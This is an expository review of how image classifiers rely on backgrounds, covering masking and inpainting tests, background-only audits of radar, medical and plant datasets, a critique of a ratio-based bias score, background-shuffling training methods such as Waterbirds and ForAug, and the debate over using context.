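The researchers cut out each jaguar and filled the hole either with black or with vegetation from FLUX.1-Fill, an image generator. They prompted it for jungle plants and no animals, which reduces the risk of generating a new jaguar. They divided the score on the background by the score on the cut-out jaguar, so a ratio above 1 means the background was more useful than the animal. The table shows six of the 16 methods they tested without further training on jaguars.

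| Method | Score on jaguar alone | Score on inpainted background | Ratio, inpainted | Ratio, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.516 | 0.848 |
| EVA-02 | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.661 | 0.940 |
| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.905 | 1.125 |
| DINOv3-ConvNeXt (pooled) | 0.208 | 0.191 | 0.920 | 1.355 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.034 | 1.009 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.166 | 1.271 |

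The background did at least as well as the jaguar for 12 of the 16 methods with a black fill, but for only three with inpainting. The study also covered networks with further training on jaguars. Across all 102 models, the average ratio was 0.501 with black and 0.396 with inpainting.

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues attribute the higher ratios mainly to the jaguar-shaped hole, which preserves information about pose and framing. In support of this, the score on the silhouette with no background averaged 0.366 times the score on the cut-out jaguar. But the generated plants may also have lowered the ratios, because the instructions asked for jungle whatever the real surroundings were. Inpainting could therefore replace a jaguar on a riverbank with a patch of forest, making two pictures of the same place look less alike. Two methods, EfficientNetV2-M and meFeM-B, scored higher with inpainting than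 with black, perhaps because the black area had disrupted them.

The study shows that the fill can change both the size of the apparent reliance and the order of similar models. Across all 102 models, the rankings by the two ratios had a correlation of 0.964, but much of this agreement comes from the large difference between models trained on jaguars and those without such training. For the 16 methods without jaguar training, the published ratios give a correlation of only about 0.62. EfficientNetV2-M, for example, has the third-highest ratio with inpainting but the fifth-lowest with black. The study concerns matching individual animals, so its numbers do not carry over to ImageNet labels.

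### Fills, errors and controls

Every fill introduces some error, so researchers can learn more by repeating a test with two fills whose errors differ. The table lists a further control for each fill.

| Fill or method | Likely errors | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey box | Unfamiliar colour lowers accuracy; size and position can raise it | Repeat with another colour, and train a network on the boxes alone |
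| Black or grey silhouette | Outline can suggest the object or a similar class | Compare with a broken mask, using several fills |
| Blur | Object remains partly visible, which raises accuracy | Test the blurred object without its background |
| Tiled background | Seams reveal the box; repetition can strengthen a background cue | Test a network trained on objects with random backgrounds |
| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | Large holes become smooth, recognisable patches | Train a network to find the filled pixels |
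| Inpainting | New content can resemble the object or hide real context | Inspect the pictures, and classify the filled area separately |
| Token dropping | Removes extra background; gaps can be unfamiliar or reveal the outline | Drop the same number of tokens from random places |
| Layer masking | Can do worse than a grey fill if the network trained with grey patches | Compare with grey, using intact and broken masks |

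## Background-only tests as audits of specialised datasets

The photographs in ImageNet come from many people and places. A specialised dataset often comes from a few sessions at a hospital, a test range or a laboratory, and the conditions during a session can reveal an image's class. If a team photographs healthy leaves on a sunny day and diseased ones on a cloudy day, the lighting identifies the class. The test images usually come from the same sessions, so a network that learns to use the lighting scores well on them but fails on photographs taken on a farm.

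Background-only accuracy can be used to check a dataset for this problem. The auditor removes the region that should determine the answer, trains a network on the rest, and compares its accuracy with chance. If accuracy is above chance, the collection procedure probably left different cues in each class's backgrounds, and a high score on the usual test may not carry over to new places.

A background can reveal the class even when it looks blank to people. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a test by Dhar and Shamir on the Yale Faces B portraits. They cropped each portrait to a blank piece of background, 20 by 20 pixels. A convolutional network trained on these pieces identified the person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. Mask leakage cannot explain the result, because cropping leaves no hole in the picture.

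### Radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from reflected radio waves. MSTAR, a public set of such images showing ten military vehicles, has been the main test of vehicle recognition in radar images for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A ConvNeXt trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times chance.

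The hole has the same size and position in every picture, so it reveals nothing about the vehicle. A radar shadow could have extended beyond a smaller hole, and Shaya cites an earlier study that reached 77.0% accuracy from shadows alone. But enlarging the square from 64 to 96 pixels lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so shadows probably contribute little, and the ground itself is the more likely source of information. Schumacher and Rosenbach had already found in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using ground that appears in both the training and test images.

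ATRNet-STAR is a newer dataset that covers 40 civilian vehicles in five scenes. Its creators presented it as an improvement on MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR with a square of 80 pixels centred on the vehicle. The table gives ConvNeXt's accuracy after training and testing on the same kind of image.

| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Position of hole only |
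|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scenes used in training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% |

The 63.3% accuracy on the standard split is 25 times chance, a larger multiple than MSTAR's only because this dataset has more classes. After correction for chance, the accuracy is 62.4%, compared with 70.3% for MSTAR.

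The standard split may also inflate the score. It divides the images at random, and Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A network may therefore recognise a patch of ground that appeared with a vehicle in its training images.

A second official split, by scene, lets us trace how the background goes from being informative to being harmful. The networks were trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. On unused images from those scenes, accuracy from the background alone was 75.6%, so the background carried a lot of information about the class. In three new scenes (factory, urban and woodland), it was 6.9%, hardly more than the position of the hole gave. The links the networks had learned between ground and class held only in the training scenes.

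The networks with access to the background also did worse in the new scenes. Accuracy was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% on the vehicle alone, and removing the background helped in all three scenes. The two networks differed only in whether they received the background, so the one that did must have used it in some way. Shaya concludes that the new backgrounds mislead the network. This is plausible, but the network trained on whole images may also have learned less about the vehicles because the background made some of that learning unnecessary. Testing that network on vehicles without backgrounds, with no retraining, would help to separate the two explanations.

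The background also accounts for only a small part of the failure. With the vehicle alone, accuracy still fell from 94.7% in the familiar scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. Some of this drop may come from ground left inside the square around the vehicle, since half of the vehicles' bounding boxes are no larger than about 45 by 45 pixels. But a team that cropped out the background in response to the audit would still have a classifier that mislabels most vehicles in new scenes.

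Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and concludes that it relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. When trained on backgrounds alone, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the standard ATRNet-STAR split, four to six points above ConvNeXt, while the two were about equal on whole images. But the background-only scores measure how much class information a network can extract from backgrounds, not how much it relies on them when classifying whole images. The results on the new scenes are better evidence of reliance, and the networks hardly differ there. Removing the background raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0.

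### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built datasets by merging collections of chest X-rays. Most took all their COVID-19 images from one repository and the other images from elsewhere, so a network could score well by recognising the source. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested this by covering the centre of each X-ray with a black square. The largest square, 300 pixels wide on images whose shorter side was 360, hid most of the lungs.

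AlexNet then classified the images by which of four collections they came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. The collections differed in contrast and image proportions, and one contained only images of children. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions barely lowered the AUC.

In a further experiment, apparently also with the lungs covered, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, then took the non-COVID-19 test images from a collection it had never seen. The AUC dropped to between 0.36 and 0.68, and was lowest, below chance, when the unseen collection was the one with children. They suggest that the network had learned what the two familiar collections looked like and labelled anything else as COVID-19.

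Merged collections remain in use for other diseases. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, examined a popular set of brain scans in which almost all the images without tumours come from one source and 36% of the test images have a near-duplicate among the training images. A background-only test on such data would detect both problems without distinguishing them, so an auditor should remove the duplicates first.

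In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) found that networks could also detect disease without seeing the lungs within a single dataset. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest and tested for five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, on X-rays with the lungs blacked out (along the outline or with a box), and on the lungs alone. When a box covered the lungs, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those facts probably do not explain the whole result.

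Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, for all five conditions. *Beyond Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for breast ultrasound. A vision transformer's class tokens separated the diagnoses more cleanly for the background (0.631 on a scale from −1 to 1) than for the lesion (0.250), though whole images scored highest (0.751). In both studies, the unfamiliar fill that replaced the removed regions may have contributed, because an image of the lesion or lungs alone can be mostly blank.

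Some of the cues outside the lungs are legitimate. The heart lies between the lungs, so a mask that follows their outline leaves an enlarged heart in view. Fluid around the lungs, another of the five conditions, can also extend beyond the mask. A high background-only score for these conditions may mean only that the auditor removed the wrong region. This explanation is less convincing for the pneumonia result with the whole box covered.

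Doctors diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from the optic disc. Sourget and colleagues found that image classification also depended on the disc, as one would hope. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc blacked out along its outline, and 0.44 with a box over it. But the dataset had only 1,345 images, and the network trained on whole images reached an AUC of just 0.68. A stronger network might find cues that this one missed.

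### Skin lesions under a black box

Skin-lesion studies have gone further than most in removing legitimate evidence. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. They blacked out the lesion along its outline, which removes colour and texture, then covered it with a box to hide the border too. Melanomas tend to be larger than harmless lesions, so they also hid the lesion's size by using a box of at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. On blank images, the AUC was 50%, the chance level.

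A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), replaced the surroundings of every lesion with the average of all the training images. The table gives the AUC for both studies on 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection.

| Treatment of the lesion | Original surroundings | Average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.3% | 81.5% |
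| Black along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Black box | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Black box over about 70% of the image or more | 71.1% | 59.8% |

When all images have the same surroundings and the lesion is covered, they differ only in the black area. The last column therefore also measures mask leakage. Even the largest box gave 59.8%, because it follows the lesion's position and grows further for very large lesions. Restoring the original surroundings raised this to 71.1%, so the skin and whatever else is at the edge of the picture must contain additional information.

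The 2019 study describes 71.1% as better than the 67% that dermatologists reached in a separate test with the lesions visible. This comparison is weak because the 157 dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of labelled images from the same archive.

To identify the cue, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven candidate artefacts by hand, including rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The networks may combine many weak cues, but the researchers think it more likely that the networks detect differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see. An audit can thus show that a cue exists without identifying it, which makes the cue hard to remove. A method for making networks unlearn the seven artefacts improved results only a little on most of the tests.

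The cue was also useful on another dataset. Networks trained on ISIC images with the largest box scored 71.5% on the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, about the same as on ISIC itself. The 2019 study suggests that the two collections share a bias. The follow-up acknowledges that the skin around a lesion may contain real diagnostic evidence, which would make some of the score legitimate. In either case, a high background-only score predicts failure on other datasets only if the cue is specific to the original collection.

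### Leaf diseases from eight pixels

PlantVillage contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves on a plain grey or black background, in 38 classes of crop and disease. Published networks exceed 98% accuracy on it. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) kept only eight pixels from each picture, one at each corner and one in the middle of each side. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the correct class from these pixels 49.0% of the time. Picking one of the 38 classes at random would be right 2.6% of the time. The classes vary in size, but none comes close to half of the images, so always picking the largest would also score well below 49.0%.

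As a control, Noyan applied the same method to handwritten digits, which have uniform backgrounds, and it scored 11.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The colour of a grey board has no natural connection with a disease, so the lighting and camera conditions must have differed between the classes. These differences need not correspond to the disease itself. If each crop was photographed in its own session, the pixels could identify the crop and narrow the possible classes.

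Removing the background does not remove this bias, because the same light falls on the leaf. Noyan cites a network by Mohanty and colleagues whose accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the background was removed, but from 99% to 31% on pictures from other sources. Noyan also tried to measure the bias in the leaf directly, by classifying each picture from a single number for its blur. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole pictures, 10.8% for backgrounds and 10.0% for leaves. These results are less convincing because, with unequal classes, 10% may be little better than always naming the largest class, and disease can change a leaf's texture, which may affect the measured blur.

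*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) tested an EfficientNet on a smaller version of PlantVillage with 15 classes. The model scored 98.97% on whole images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. Chance is 6.7%, but the largest class makes up 15.5% of the images, so 15.5% is the safer baseline.

The 23.58% cannot be compared with Noyan's 49.0% because Noyan trained on backgrounds, while Molhi and colleagues tested a network whose final training mixed whole images, bare leaves and leaves on random backgrounds, partly to make it ignore the background. They report the three scores only for this final network, so we cannot tell how much that training helped. Their masks select the leaf by fixed ranges of colour. They acknowledge that the masks can fail on discoloured leaves and leave traces of the outline, so some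 of the "background" may show the disease itself.

### Why a ratio of scores is not a share of the decision

Molhi and colleagues summarise their test as

$$\text{BBC} = \frac{a_{\text{whole}} - a_{\text{background}}}{a_{\text{whole}}} = \frac{98.97 - 23.58}{98.97} = 0.762,$$

and take this to mean that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. The arithmetic is right, but the interpretation doesn't follow.

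One problem is that the score does not correct for chance. A network that ignored backgrounds and guessed at random when the leaf was missing would still get 6.7% of the backgrounds right. Its score would be 0.93, although the leaf determined every correct answer on whole images. If it always chose the largest class when the leaf was missing, its score would be 0.84.

The ratio also depends on which part is removed. Leaves alone gave 96.62% accuracy, which is 97.6% of the accuracy on whole images. By the same reasoning, the background would be responsible for only the remaining 2.4%, not 23.8%. The two calculations disagree because many images can be classified from either part, and a ratio cannot divide that overlap between the two.

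Three rules show how far the score can go wrong. Two come from the tractor-and-tram example, applied here to leaves, and the third needs both the leaf and the background. There are again two equally common classes, and the leaf and the background each identify the class perfectly.

| Rule | Whole image | Leaf only | Background only | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the leaf; if there is none, guess | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
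| Go by the leaf; if there is none, go by the background | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Use both together; if either is missing, guess | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

A classifier that never uses the background gets the same score as one that cannot work without it. The classifier with a score of zero, which supposedly indicates the greatest dependence on backgrounds, uses the leaf whenever the image contains one.

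Shapley values, which Shaya mentions as a tool in earlier radar work, offer a more consistent division. They average a part's contribution over every order in which one could add the parts. With $a_L$, $a_B$ and $a_{LB}$ for the accuracies with the leaf, the background and both, and $a_\emptyset$ for the accuracy with neither, the leaf's contribution is

$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_L - a_\emptyset) + (a_{LB} - a_B)\right].$$

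If $a_\emptyset$ is 6.7%, this gives the leaf 82.7 of the 92.3 points above chance, or 90%. With a baseline of 15.5%, the leaf's share is 94%. These shares add up to one, but the method splits the overlap equally, which is a convention and not a finding about the network. The shares also divide accuracy over a whole test set, so they don't explain any single answer. The three accuracies, with a suitable baseline, are more informative than any one number calculated from them.

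### A dataset that passes

*ICONIC-444* reports this audit on its own images, which show small objects falling through a sorting machine in front of a blue light. The classes were recorded one at a time, so any drift in the lighting could have made a class identifiable from its background. To prevent this, the camera and lights were checked against a reference target. The audit replaced each almond with the same blue as the background, which should leave little or no visible hole.

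| ResNet-18 trained on | Original images | Background replaced with plain blue | Almond replaced with plain blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Background replaced | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Almond replaced | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

The almond task has seven classes, so chance is 14.3% if they are equal in size. The network scored 18.81% on all three kinds of image, even those that show the almonds. The simplest explanation is that it gave every image the same label and that this class makes up 18.81% of the test images, so the score need not indicate a leak. The two scores of 13.97% probably have a similar cause. The training loss also supports this explanation, since it stayed near $\ln 7$, the loss of a network that gives all seven classes equal probability.

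A network that scores at chance on backgrounds alone may still use the background in combination with the object, as the last rule in the leaf example shows. In the middle row, a network trained without the original backgrounds reached 94.97%, almost as much as the ordinary network's 95.60%, so the backgrounds can add very little even in combination. The ordinary network did lose about four points when the background changed, perhaps because the edges around the almonds were altered.

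Neither test would detect an artefact in the object's appearance, such as its magnification. The creators cropped each image to a size based on the largest object expected in its class, then resized all the images for the network. If two classes of almond had different crop sizes, one would appear more magnified than the other. The network could learn that difference, which would not show in an empty blue picture.

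## Training on shuffled backgrounds

An audit can show that a dataset's backgrounds reveal the class, but not that they cause the errors of a network trained on it. Researchers can test this by pasting each training object onto a randomly chosen background, so that the background no longer predicts the label. If a network trained on these images does equally well on matching and mismatched backgrounds, learning the link between background and label is probably one cause of the background gap in ordinary networks.

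### Breaking and reversing the link

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others. In the table, "matching" refers to the Mixed-Same test pictures, "random" to Mixed-Rand, "next class" to Mixed-Next, and "no object" to tiled backgrounds.

| Trained on | Matching | Random | Next class | No object | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
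| Original | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% | 86.0% |
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 75.0% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% | 52.3% |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of the original photographs raised accuracy from 53.6% to 71.5% on random backgrounds and from 48.8% to 71.1% on consistently wrong ones. The BG-gap fell from 20.2 to −0.2 points.

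The edges of pasted objects probably don't explain this result. They may stand out more against a mismatched background, and the network trained on Mixed-Rand had plenty of practice with such edges. But the network in the Mixed-Next row also trained on mismatched pictures. Its backgrounds always came from the class after the object's, so they predicted the label by a different rule. It did best on test pictures that followed this rule and worst on matching backgrounds. On backgrounds alone it scored below the 11.1% chance level, as expected if it had learned to associate each background with the class before it.

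Matching backgrounds therefore help a network only when its training pictures linked them to the right label, and they hurt when those pictures linked them to a wrong one.

### Why accuracy fell on ordinary photographs

Training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%. The network could not learn to use the background as a cue, and it also learned from pasted pictures, some with badly cut objects. Mixed-Same helps separate these causes because its pictures were also pasted but kept the link between background and class. A network trained on it scored 75.0%, so 10.9 points of the drop occurred even with the link intact. Breaking the link lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

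Lost context may account for some of the 10.9 points, but the rough cut-outs in the training pictures are probably the main cause. Training on Mixed-Same barely improved accuracy even on Mixed-Same test pictures, from 73.8% to 74.4%.

Of the two networks trained on pasted pictures, the one that could learn the background cue scored 3.1 points higher than the other on matching backgrounds and 20.2 points lower on random ones.

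### Variety and context in a small dataset

In an earlier study, *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dundar and Garcia-Dorado (2017) tried shuffling backgrounds to get more from a small training set. They segmented 500 STL-10 pictures by hand, 50 for each of ten classes, and filled the holes in the backgrounds with patches from the surroundings. They then trained a small convolutional network on various combinations and tested it on ordinary photographs.

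| Training pictures | Possible combinations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 47.4% |
| Background only | 500 | 31.3% |
| Object on grey | 500 | 28.7% |
| Object on the average colour of its background | 500 | 36.7% |
| Object on backgrounds from its own class | 25,000 | 54.4% |
| Object on backgrounds from all classes | 250,000 | 48.5% |

Neither grey nor fully shuffled backgrounds contain information about the class, yet networks trained on them differ in accuracy by 20 points, so losing the background cue can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a network trained on plain grey never has to separate an object from a scene during training.

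Mixing backgrounds within a class adds variety while keeping the background as a cue to the class, and it gave the best result. Mixing them across classes removed that cue and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, although it offered ten times as many combinations. All the test photographs had their usual backgrounds, so the study measured the loss from shuffling but not its benefit on unusual backgrounds.

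### Shuffling at the scale of ImageNet

Shuffling can raise accuracy on ordinary pictures when the cut-outs are better and the training set includes some unaltered photographs. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to cut out ImageNet's objects and an inpainting program to fill the holes. During training, they pasted each object at a random position and a varied size onto a background from any class. They also mixed in unaltered photographs, and increased their share as training went on.

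Training on shuffled backgrounds raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 81.1% for ViT-B and from 78.3% to 78.8% for ResNet-50, while DeiT-S stayed at about 80%. Changes in the objects' size and position probably account for part of the gains. But in a comparison on a smaller dataset that varied only the choice of background, backgrounds drawn from all classes gave higher accuracy than the object's original background or backgrounds from its own class.

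The researchers also added the parts of the method to a small vision transformer one at a time:

- Pasting objects onto whole photographs, which still contained their own objects, gave 43.0%.
- Removing those objects by inpainting raised accuracy to 68.7%.
- Mixing in original photographs raised it to 81.2%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training.

When the training set left out the original photographs, shuffling backgrounds lowered accuracy by about ten points, similar to the drop on ImageNet-9. Including the originals makes the training images more like the test images, but it also restores some of the link between background and class, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

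The gap between usual and unusual backgrounds still narrowed for the transformers. Nauen and colleagues describe their ImageNet-9 measure as comparing random with original backgrounds, so a network would also score better if it coped well with pasted edges. The gap also narrowed on CounterAnimal, which avoids that problem by using photographs of animals in common and rare surroundings.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

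Waterbirds is a widely used test for methods that try to break the link between background and label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. They labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird according to its species. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

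| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and went by the background would be right on 95% of such pictures. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points, because that group makes up 1.2% of the set. Researchers therefore report accuracy for the group where the network does worst,

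$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g,$$

where $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$. The classifier that goes by the background scores zero. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between land and water, so that even the rare groups have enough pictures.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it may have memorised these exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% and the average was 95.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

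Their remedy, group DRO, leaves the pictures unchanged and trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With the same penalty, the network reached 84.6% accuracy in the worst group. The method requires a background label for every training picture and some pictures of objects against atypical backgrounds.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with only two labels and four kinds of scene, and its creators chose how strongly bird type is linked to background. They tuned the training using validation pictures with balanced backgrounds, and they acknowledge that ordinary validation data would be skewed. Worst-group accuracy also reflects class imbalance as well as background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so a network that tends to predict "landbird" for ambiguous pictures would do worse on waterbirds against any background.

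### Automated Background Swapping

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, June 2026) presents a method for shuffling backgrounds without exceptions or a full set of masks. The method first trains a small network, the detector, to mark which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours labelling 287 pictures to train the detector.

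The detector then processes the whole training set. A strict threshold selects the squares to cut out, so that little background comes with the bird, and a looser one selects the squares to erase, so that little of the bird remains. An inpainting network fills the erased area. The program rotates, resizes and moves each cut-out before pasting it onto a random background, and the classifier trains on the resulting images.

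The table compares this method with other ways of training a ResNet-50. DFR retrains only the last layer, on a dataset with groups of equal size. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also edits objects and backgrounds, but requires a mask for every picture. "Overall" is accuracy on the whole balanced test set, and "no exceptions" means every training bird was on its usual background.

| Method | Worst group | Overall | Worst group, no exceptions | Overall, no exceptions |
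|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Automated Background Swapping | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

If the training data contains no exceptions to the usual pairings of bird and background, nothing in it indicates whether the label refers to the bird or to the scene, so reweighting groups can't help. Swapping backgrounds creates the missing combinations. Ordinary training scored 74.9% here and 60.0% in the original study, so these figures are comparable only within one study.

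Waterbirds also suits this method unusually well, because its test pictures are themselves birds pasted onto scenes. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3% in one hard version, but in an easy one it was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. On a set of generated vehicles, it rose from 9.5% to 87.2%, but none of these tests uses unedited photographs.

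Labelling too many squares as "bird" in the detector's training data did little harm, but labelling too few caused a large drop in accuracy, probably because parts of the bird were missing from the cut-outs and left in the backgrounds. Filling the gap left by the bird with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour, instead of inpainting it, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Inpainting had a large effect in *ForAug*, but there the alternative was to leave a second object in the picture.

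The general form of the method requires a label for each picture's misleading attribute, here land or water, so that it can draw both equally often. Roder and Schweighofer instead pick a class at random and take a background from one of its pictures. With a 95% link between class and background, this gives land half of the time even without the labels. They also tried picking any background at random, which gives land about three-quarters of the time but still breaks the link. Worst-group accuracy was between 91.7% and 93.8% with all three approaches, so the labels added little.

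The user still needs some knowledge of the misleading attribute. They must already suspect the background, because swapping backgrounds does not remove a misleading cue on the object. The researchers also tuned the settings of every method partly by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, and calculating that accuracy requires knowing each picture's background.

### Should a classifier ignore the background?

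Those who want classifiers to ignore the background argue that a link between place and label may not hold when someone uses the classifier in a new place. In the radar study, removing the background improved accuracy in new scenes. The ImageNet-9 results also indicate that classifiers can ignore the background without losing much accuracy, at least when the objects are clear.

Some researchers instead treat surroundings as legitimate evidence. Xiao and colleagues themselves note that people use context, and may need it when the object is blurred or distorted. Bersch and colleagues describe backgrounds as structured information about the class rather than noise. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background "spurious". In one of their examples, CLIP labels a tight crop of a car "plug" but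 recognises the car in the full picture. In another, the context misleads CLIP, which recognises an apple in the crop but labels the full picture "tennis ball".

They propose keeping both sources. A detection program suggests boxes that may contain an object and gives each a score $w$ for how much it looks like one. The classifier labels each crop and the whole picture, with confidences $p_k$ and $p_F$. The method takes the crop $k$ with the largest $w_k p_k$ and uses its label if

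$$w_k p_k > w_1 p_F,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest box score in the picture. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture. The table gives accuracies for a small ConvNeXt. For fungi and Spawrious, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the crops.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
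| Fungus species | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Animals in rare surroundings | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Spawrious | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Removing the surroundings lowered accuracy on fungi, many of which grow in particular habitats, and on Hard ImageNet, although the researchers attribute the Hard ImageNet loss to misplaced boxes. It raised accuracy where the surroundings were rare or misleading. Some of that gain comes from the object appearing larger after cropping. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre of the picture gave 37.5%, nearly as much as locating the object first.

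Combining the two predictions recovered most of the benefit of each, partly because averaging or choosing between two predictions often helps anyway. But on Spawrious the combination did 11 points worse than the crop alone, so keeping the context still hurt performance when the context was wrong.

Which goal is better therefore depends on how often the background misleads. The ImageNet-9 networks trained on pasted pictures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures have random backgrounds and the rest have matching ones. The network that learned the link gains 3.1 points on the matching pictures and loses 20.2 on the random ones, so the two networks are equally accurate when

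$$3.1(1-q) = 20.2q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q \approx 13\%.$$

Above that share, the network that ignores backgrounds is more accurate. The threshold would be higher for objects that are hard to see, such as hockey pucks and snorkels, because more of the correct answers for these objects depend on the background.
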